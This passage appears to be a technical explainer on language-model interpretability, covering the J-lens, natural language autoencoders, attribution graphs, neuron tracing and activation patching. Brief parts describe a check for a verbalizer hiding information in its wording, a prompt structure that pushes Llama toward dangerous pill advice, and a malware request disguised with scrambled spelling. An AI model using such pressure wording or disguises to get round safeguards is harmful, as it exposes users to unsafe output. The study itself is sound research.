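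Swapping the unspoken middle step in this way gave the intended answer in 70% of 50 similar prompts on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle steps took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the number, and that the swap didn't work just because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

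Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns a map for each layer that best predicts the model's final output. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens found those steps most reliably. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last because it tended to show the coming answer instead of the steps before it. The tuned lens predicted the next token best and the J-lens worst, so how well a lens predicts an answer early is a poor measure of how well it shows the reasoning behind that answer.

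The J-lens covers only a small part of the stream. About 25 token directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions would. But this small part has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In 90 two-step prompts, the researchers split the representation of the middle step into the part the lens covers and the remainder. Swapping only the covered part produced the intended answer 61% of the time, even though it usually held just 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped later layers from changing the covered part in response.

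Another experiment shows how a reader could misinterpret the lens when explaining a single prediction. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then called the passage French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence alone doesn't show that an output depended on it.

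In the other experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model for the line length, numbers did appear. The model can evidently use information that the lens does not show.

The lens's readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit by scoring candidate phrases against the stream, but this method needs a way to generate suitable candidates.

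*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment, says the J-lens is an imperfect approximation that may not help in a particular investigation, but adds that almost no interpretability method is guaranteed to. It says the lens or a successor could become a standard tool, partly because it is easier to make than an SAE. Fitting the lens takes no training, and ten prompts were enough for it to beat the older lenses.

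### Translating the stream into prose

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a hidden activation in a passage of text instead of single words. Like a sparse autoencoder, it converts the residual stream into another form and then reconstructs it, but the intermediate form is a text of up to about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

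It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives h, the stream at one position and one layer, in place of a word in its prompt. It then writes a description, z.
- The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces an estimate, ĥ. It uses only the model's layers up to the one that h came from.

Training reduces the average squared error:

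error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor is trained by regression, with the real h as the target, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same h, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

To measure progress, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

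FVE = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average h)

An FVE of 0 means the description was no better than a guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, leaving 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

The error formula doesn't require readable text. In early experiments, some verbalizers came to write garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty during training also helped keep the text readable. However, the descriptions may sound like plausible accounts of a model's thoughts partly because they imitate the ones Claude wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which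 they did not study carefully.

### Checking the descriptions

Nobody has a complete list of what a residual stream represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information that it should contain. For example, when a text implies a user's occupation without stating it, a grader can check whether the description mentions the occupation. Scores improved during training on all three Claude models tested, but some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that NLAs improve with training but don't show that they reveal anything a reader couldn't infer from the text.

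The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer was hiding information in its choice of words. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. The descriptions also generally agreed with active SAE features, though they often included details too specific to confirm from those features.

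Many of the specific statements were nevertheless false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text did not mention that source. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked such claims against the original texts, and three patterns emerged:

- Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details.
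- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but this was too noisy to settle individual cases.

The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training. These checks cover only statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the prompt. No similar check exists for statements about what the model inferred or intended, which matter most in an explanation.

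### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Suppose a verbalizer wrote "German" for every French text and "French" for every German one. If the reconstructor learned the same reversal, it would rebuild each activation just as accurately, even though every description was wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, which even a wrong description can do.

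A complete reversal is unlikely because both parts start with a normal understanding of English, and an experiment also counts against it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and changed related words to match. They rebuilt the stream from both versions and added the difference to the real stream. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". This should not have worked if the words had arbitrary private meanings. But the researchers changed all the references to the rabbit together, so the test supports the description's overall theme and not each sentence.

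False details are much harder to rule out. Suppose a text about the Joseon dynasty produces a similar stream whether or not it names the dynasty's annals. The verbalizer can then mention the annals in both cases with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and the detail might even help the reconstructor by making the theme clearer. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may infer something plausible from the stream that the original model never inferred.

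A strange description may still be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The paper argues that this is unlikely to be a true account of the computation, but that nobody can rule it out, since the model might have represented dogs for some reason.

Several groups have tried to make the descriptions more reliable:

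- *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, because a single reconstruction score can hide false statements among true ones.
- Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the verbalizer to convey the range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single best estimate. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this limited the growth in unsupported claims that came with ordinary training. Anthropic saw no such growth in its Claude models, so the problem may depend on the model or the training method.
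- Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. This recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest earlier method. A reader can compare the reconstructed text with the real prompt, but recovering the prompt is easier than finding out what the model concluded from it.

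Computing power is another constraint. Training an NLA for the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, after the initial training on summaries. Neuronpedia (2026) hosts ready-made NLAs for open models, but each description still requires generating about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

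For a single puzzling answer, they recommend reading the descriptions at several neighbouring tokens, looking for recurring themes, and testing those themes by other means. An NLA's description can be evidence that the model represented a rabbit at the end of the line, but it can't identify which numbers in the stream led to that description or which earlier units produced those numbers.

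## Following one prediction from input to output

To find out which earlier units produced an activation, we have to trace contributions back toward the input. In the small network, this takes only multiplication. On the input (2, 1, 3), input times gradient gives x1 a contribution of 8, which comes from two paths:

- x1 raises h1. The value of x1, its weight to h1 and h1's weight to the output multiply to 2 × 1 × 3 = 6.
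- x1 lowers h3, which counts against the output. This adds 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 2.

Repeating the calculation for the other inputs and the biases fills in the rest of the table.

| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Through h3 | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| x2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.75 | −3 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Biases | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

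The last column holds the input contributions, and the bottom row holds the hidden units' products. A person who saw only the 8 for x1 would not know that a quarter of it came from keeping h3 low.

Unlike LIME, SHAP and input times gradient, paths also distinguish this network from the version with g in place of h1. In that version, g is off on this input, so the 6 from x1 reaches the output without passing through a hidden unit.

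Larger networks have too many paths to list. At a single token position in GPT-2 small, a path can pass through any one of 3,072 neurons, or none, in each of 12 layers. That makes about 7 × 10⁴¹ paths, not counting those through attention. An attribution graph is more compact because it records each connection between two units once.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that Anthropic developed for language models. It begins by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder stands in for one MLP, but here each learned feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

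- fₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ · xₖ)
- ŷₖ = D₁ₖ · f₁ + D₂ₖ · f₂ + … + Dₖₖ · fₖ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, fₖ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷₖ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared error across all layers plus a penalty on active features.

The cross-layer design shortens the paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder used Copenhagen features only in the first layer, and the average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3. But the longer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, which the shorter graph leaves out. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents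 how the model works.

Putting the transcoder in place of every MLP creates a replacement model. The best one for a small 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fit the replacement model to the one prompt they want to explain:

- At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate.
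- As in RelP, they freeze the attention weights and normalization factors, using the values from the original model's run on the prompt.

The fitted model now reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. The added differences correct any transcoder error, however large, so the match is not evidence that the features perform the same computation as the neurons.

The only non-linear steps left are the features' own thresholds, which makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product:

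edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight measures how well the vectors that s adds to the residual stream match what t reads from it. It includes every route through the stream and the frozen attention heads, but excludes routes through other features. All the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. In the small network, h1 has an edge of 2 from x1 and an edge of −1 from x2, which add up to its activation of 1.

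The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens. It also has error nodes, which represent the differences added back to the MLP outputs. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to it ends there.

### Reducing the graph to a readable size

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which parts to keep, a program first turns the edges into shares: it drops their signs and divides each by the total entering the same node. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If A is the table of shares, then

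B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other without listing the paths. I is the identity matrix.

In the small network, if we ignore the biases, h1 supplies 3/5 of what enters the output and h3 supplies 1/5. Since x1 supplies 2/3 of what enters h1 and 2/5 of what enters h3, its influence is 3/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 2/5 = 0.48. The influence of x2 is 0.28 and that of x3 is 0.24. Influence does not depend on direction, so the graph keeps units that work strongly against the answer as well as those that support it.

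By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt, a graph of 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the input to its nodes, weighted by influence, compared with 70% for a graph of 55 nodes and 58% for one of 27.

A person then reads the descriptions of the remaining features and combines similar ones into groups called supernodes. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalization. They can share a box in the final diagram because all three promote the same later features and only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic grouping methods, but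 none covered every kind of group they needed.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin with learned features

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

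The graph shows two chains that meet near the end:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin".

"Dallas" also has direct positive connections to "Austin", so the model appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. But one late-layer feature lowers the logit of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

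They then changed the activations in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

In another test, the researchers took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorized shortcut from Dallas to Austin would not explain why the answer changed to California's capital. The researchers chose their feature groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. However, the test does not measure how much the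 shortcut contributed to the original answer.

### The same question with neurons

Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same question and traced its neurons. They needed no transcoder, so their graph has no error nodes. They used RelP to score both neurons and connections, and expressed each connection as a share of the output:

flow from s to t = (contribution of s to t ÷ activation of t) × contribution of t to the output

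In the small network, x1 contributes 2 to h1, whose activation is 1, and h1 contributes 3 to the output. The flow along this path is 2/1 × 3 = 6, which is the path's value in the table. The formula divides by h1's activation because Llama's neurons can have negative activations and still raise an output.

In tests of connections on the subject-verb agreement task, counting only the direct influence of one neuron on another gave better circuits than also counting routes through other neurons. But more than 80% faithfulness still required about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons. A graph with few neurons can therefore still have far too many connections for a person to follow.

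For the Dallas question, automatic tracing found 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups as in the Anthropic study: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

The labels are less precise than they seem. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One "say Austin" neuron is described in terms of words ending in "un". The labels make sense for a prompt where Dallas is the only city and "Austin" is the answer, but they would be misleading as general descriptions.

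To test each group, the researchers multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name another state's capital. The "state" neurons may still have helped, but this test did not show that the answer depended on them.

A further test used a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, which is described as responding to the word "is" when it refers to state capitals. The researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 across 50 questions about different cities. In most of the questions, this switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". We would expect this if the model had already found the state and this neuron helped turn it into a capital.

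Finding the same six groups in a different model, with a different kind of unit, is encouraging. But the researchers knew the Anthropic diagram when they chose 23 neurons and set aside the other 234, so their choices partly explain the close match. The steering results are better evidence because the researchers could not choose how the model would respond.

### What the graphs leave out

The most serious gap is that a graph built with fixed attention weights shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" and stops there. Models commonly solve such prompts with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed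 it. The graph omits the interesting step, which is finding the earlier "Aunt".

The gap is worse when nobody can guess the missing step. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. Even after finding three features that were active on correct options and played a crucial role, the researchers could explain only part of what happened.

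Adding attention to the graph is difficult because a head's score depends on two token positions at once, so the score has to be attributed to pairs of features. In the largest Haiku transcoder, an average of 235 features are active on each token. Two tokens therefore have about 55,000 feature pairs, and each head weights those pairs differently. Tracing neurons with RelP also leaves attention scores unexplained.

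Error nodes can also block a trace. In one example, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

The graphs also omit inactive units. When the small network receives (1, 2, 3), h1 is inactive, so it would not appear in the graph, even though its inactivity is the main reason the output falls from 2.5 to −1. To find such units in a language model, Ameisen and colleagues compare two similar prompts and look for features that are active on only one of them.

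Even the steps that appear in a graph may differ from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another, as calculated from the graph, and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they changed activations in both the fitted replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

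Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is hard to quantify. They also say that their published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review of replications by five organizations, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen add that each graph describes a single run. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

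### The labour of tracing

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) cites an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt. Most of this time is spent working out what the features do and grouping them. People had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the five-organization review. At two hours each, analysing them all would take one person about seven years of full-time work.

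Birardi's method, probe prompting, groups features by how they behave on related prompts. A language model identifies the concepts in the original prompt and writes variations that change the content but keep the sentence structure. The method then sorts the features by fixed rules. For example, a feature belongs to a "say X" group if it is in layer 7 or later and consistently peaks on linking words such as "is", just before the model being explained would produce X.

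Birardi tested this on five prompts with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Features and tokens accounted for an average of 83% of the input to each node in the simplified graphs, compared with 90% in the full graphs. The share of influence that travelled all the way from the prompt to the answer through identified features fell further, from 70% to 54%. The groups' activation patterns were also much more consistent than those of groups from a geometric method, but this comparison favours probe prompting, which uses activation patterns to form its groups.

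The 2025 study did not test its groups by changing activations. The later version of the work, Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, criticizes existing automatic labels for often lacking such tests.

### Grouping neurons by what they do

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for neurons, from tracing to written descriptions. For each neuron, it calculates how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects.

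Each comparison gives a similarity between −1 and 1. ADAG replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

If two neurons score 0.9 for similarity in the words they respond to but 0.1 for similarity in their effects on the output, their combined score is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. The low score helps keep neurons that raise an answer apart from those that lower it. Mixing them would make a group's overall effect look small even if its members had large effects.

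Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs, and a simulator scores each description by using it to predict the contributions. On the hand-made groups from the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as a human expert's for inputs (0.774 versus 0.779) and higher for outputs (0.812 versus 0.648). The automatic score was the best of 20 attempts for each group, which gave the language model an advantage.

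ADAG's rerun of the Dallas question also addresses the concern about hand-picked neurons. It traced the full set of capital-city questions and divided the neurons into 64 groups. Without any changes, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating most groups made little difference, but three results match their groups' automatic labels well:

| Group ablated | Result |
|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
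| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

This is more convincing than the hand-made diagram because nobody chose the neurons for their descriptions and the test only switched them off. People still had to choose the number of groups. ADAG also compared the neurons across many related questions. Someone investigating one unexpected answer might have to write those questions first.

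Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to analyse a prompt that can lead Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about "ridiculous" earlier advice, has five pills left and is in a hurry, and the model may recommend taking all five at once. They traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its responses to the original prompt. The rate rose to 88% after they ablated a group of 13 neurons that seemed to steer the model toward safe answers about pills, and to 90% after they doubled the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous".

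The experiment shows that these neurons strongly affect the advice, and suggests that a specific word makes the prompt work. But ablating the safety group also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%, so those neurons probably do more than their label suggests. Ablating another group eliminated harmful advice, but that group seems to help the model follow instructions in general.

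### Asking a language model to read the graph

A simpler approach is to have a language model group the features using their descriptions. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) do this with GPT-5 mini in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. The model forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, then merges or removes groups in a final pass. Grouping the features costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of about 585.

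The automatic groups were compared with human annotations of 15 graphs. Given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, a language model had to pick out the one feature that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% to 83% for automatic groups of similar size. When it had to identify text that activated the group's features, it scored about 82% for both. By these measures, the automatic groups are at least as coherent as the human ones, but neither measure tests whether the graph as a whole explains the answer.

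The method found a group of features for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely and doubling it made the right answer more likely, even on questions the model had answered incorrectly.

Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another model choose ten for people to review, two of which were interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests the model was already representing the river when it chose "Fork".

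The method ignores each feature's layer, token position and connections to other features. On arithmetic questions, its labels were too coarse to reveal the known steps. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues use several cooperating AI agents that do follow the connections. A user can ask whether irrelevant features drove a prediction, and the agents search the graph for an answer.

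## Testing an explanation by changing the activations

An attribution graph or a list of described neurons is a hypothesis about what happened inside a network. Researchers can test it by rerunning the network on the same input with the relevant activations changed and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

Suppose that a network labelled a photograph "wolf", and the proposed explanation is that 20 units detected snow and raised the "wolf" logit. A test has four steps:

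1. Write down what should happen if the explanation is true. Here, switching off the 20 units should lower the "wolf" logit relative to "husky".
2. Switch off the units and rerun the network.
3. Switch off 20 other units instead, and repeat this with many different sets.
4. Compare the results.

If changing the snow units' activations lowers the logit difference by 3, and doing the same to each of 100 random sets of units never lowers it by more than 0.5, the snow units clearly mattered. If many random sets also lower it by 3 when changed, the network is probably just sensitive to damage.

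A random set of units can be too weak a control, because most units are close to zero on any one photograph and switching them off changes almost nothing. A fairer control uses units from the same layers with similar activations. Even then, the comparison only shows that the 20 units are important, and units that detect fur might pass the same test. To support the claim that the units detect snow, the tester needs a prediction that would be false if they detected fur, for example that switching them off has little effect on a photograph of a wolf on grass.

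Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which change components one at a time to find candidates, from confirmatory ones, which change many at once to check a finished hypothesis. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a ten-step checklist for auditing such work. The steps include repeating some of the results, trying other measures and prompts, and looking for redundant units and units that make the answer less likely.

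### Copying activations from another prompt

Switching off a unit removes everything its activation conveyed. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the activation with one from a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment with three runs:

- Run "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
- Run "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome".
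- Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

The other prompt is the baseline, so it determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give three options for the Colosseum prompt. Using an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language, and using "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" shows which part of the model selects the fact to recall.

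Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the answer of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer. The reverse tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the answer in the corrupted run.

The two-unit networks show how much the results can differ. Suppose a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the output has the same values.

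| Network | Clean run, with a corrupted | Corrupted run, with a restored | Conclusion about a |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | Sufficient but not necessary |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | Necessary but not sufficient |

According to *PatchLens*, if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. The second network is a counterexample, because its output depends on *a* but restoring *a* alone has no effect.

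Tests of sufficiency can also make a late unit look like the whole explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already includes the head's effect. Tests of necessity also identify the head. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream after the last layer, at the last position, always restores the answer but doesn't show how the model computed it.

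Path patching lets a changed activation reach only one chosen later component. It can show whether an attention head affects the output directly or through a particular neuron.

### Replacement values the network never produces

Suppose the small network had both h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and the alternative unit g = ReLU(x2 − x1). On the input (2, 1, 3), only h1 is active, and on (1, 2, 3), only g is. If we copy g from the second run into the first, both units are active. No input can do this, because x1 and x2 can't each be greater than the other. The later layers never received this combination during training, so their response to it may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

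Setting activations to zero often causes larger distortions. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied an attention head in the small open model Pythia-160M that had only the final normalization after it. On some tokens the head directly raised the right answer's logit, yet setting its output to zero raised that logit further. Zeroing the output shrank the residual stream, so the normalization scaled up everything that remained.

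They measured this shrinkage for another head in the same layer, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The stream shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used an average, and on 100% when they used zero. They recommend freezing the normalization factor, using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation.

Adding random noise to the input is another common way to corrupt a prompt, but if there is slightly too little noise, the model can still answer correctly. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends replacing words with similar ones instead, and reports tentative evidence that some forms of corruption put models into abnormal states.

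A change can also be larger than the tester intended. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express the size of a change as a dose, which we can write as

λ = (new activation − midpoint) / (original activation − midpoint)

The midpoint is the average of a unit's activations on two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it. A λ of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint so that it no longer differs between the prompts, and −1 replaces it with the unit's activation on the other prompt.

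Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2, so setting the unit to zero gives a λ of −2. A tester who does this to remove the unit's signal instead pushes the unit well past its value for the false statement. Setting the unit to an average activation gives a λ near 0 for typical pairs, but can give one far from 0 for pairs with similar activations. Choosing λ directly, between −1 and 1, avoids both problems.

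### Later layers that compensate

Removing a component may have little effect because later layers make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect* by replacing the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the output of attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance.

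The compensation came from a later attention layer, which increased its contribution, and from late MLPs that lowered the leading answer's logit less than usual. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout teaches models to cope with missing components.

Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

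self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to normalization, though they consider this figure rough.

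A few neurons often did much of the self-repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair on at most 16% of the tokens examined. A tester therefore can't correct the result for one prompt with an average rate of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest. Important components therefore still tend to stand out, but borderline ones may not.

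Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent repair comes from units that were already active before the removal. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The logit would also fall by 0.3 if a normally inactive backup head added 0.7 once the first head was gone. Halving the first head's output can distinguish the two cases, because the logit falls by 0.15 with the opposing neuron and by 0.5 with a backup that stays inactive until the signal has disappeared.

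They applied this idea to four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They changed these neurons by different doses and measured the contributions of later units, which included neurons and directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLPs. Of 81 such units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, and of these, 52 worked against the neurons' signal and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well.

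This is good evidence that some apparent repair is the loss of existing opposition. A full explanation of the original prediction should then include the opposing units as well as the supporting ones. However, the main experiments covered a single task, and the researchers chose later units that promote or suppress words about truth. They also tested GPT-2 small on identifying who received an object, a task on which earlier researchers had reported backup heads. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. A different mechanism may explain the other three.

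A tester can ablate units in groups, or hold later units at their original activations to isolate a change's direct effect on the prediction. Changing an activation by several different amounts can show whether a later unit responds steadily or switches on abruptly.

### Patching through a pathway the network does not use

Researchers sometimes patch a direction instead of whole units, replacing only the part of the activations that lies along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can change an output as expected even when the network doesn't normally use that direction.

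Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- h1 = x, with an outgoing weight of 0
- h2 = 0 for every input, with an outgoing weight of 2
- h3 = x, with an outgoing weight of 1

Only h3 carries the input to the output. We then patch a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally.

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
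|---|---|---|---|---|
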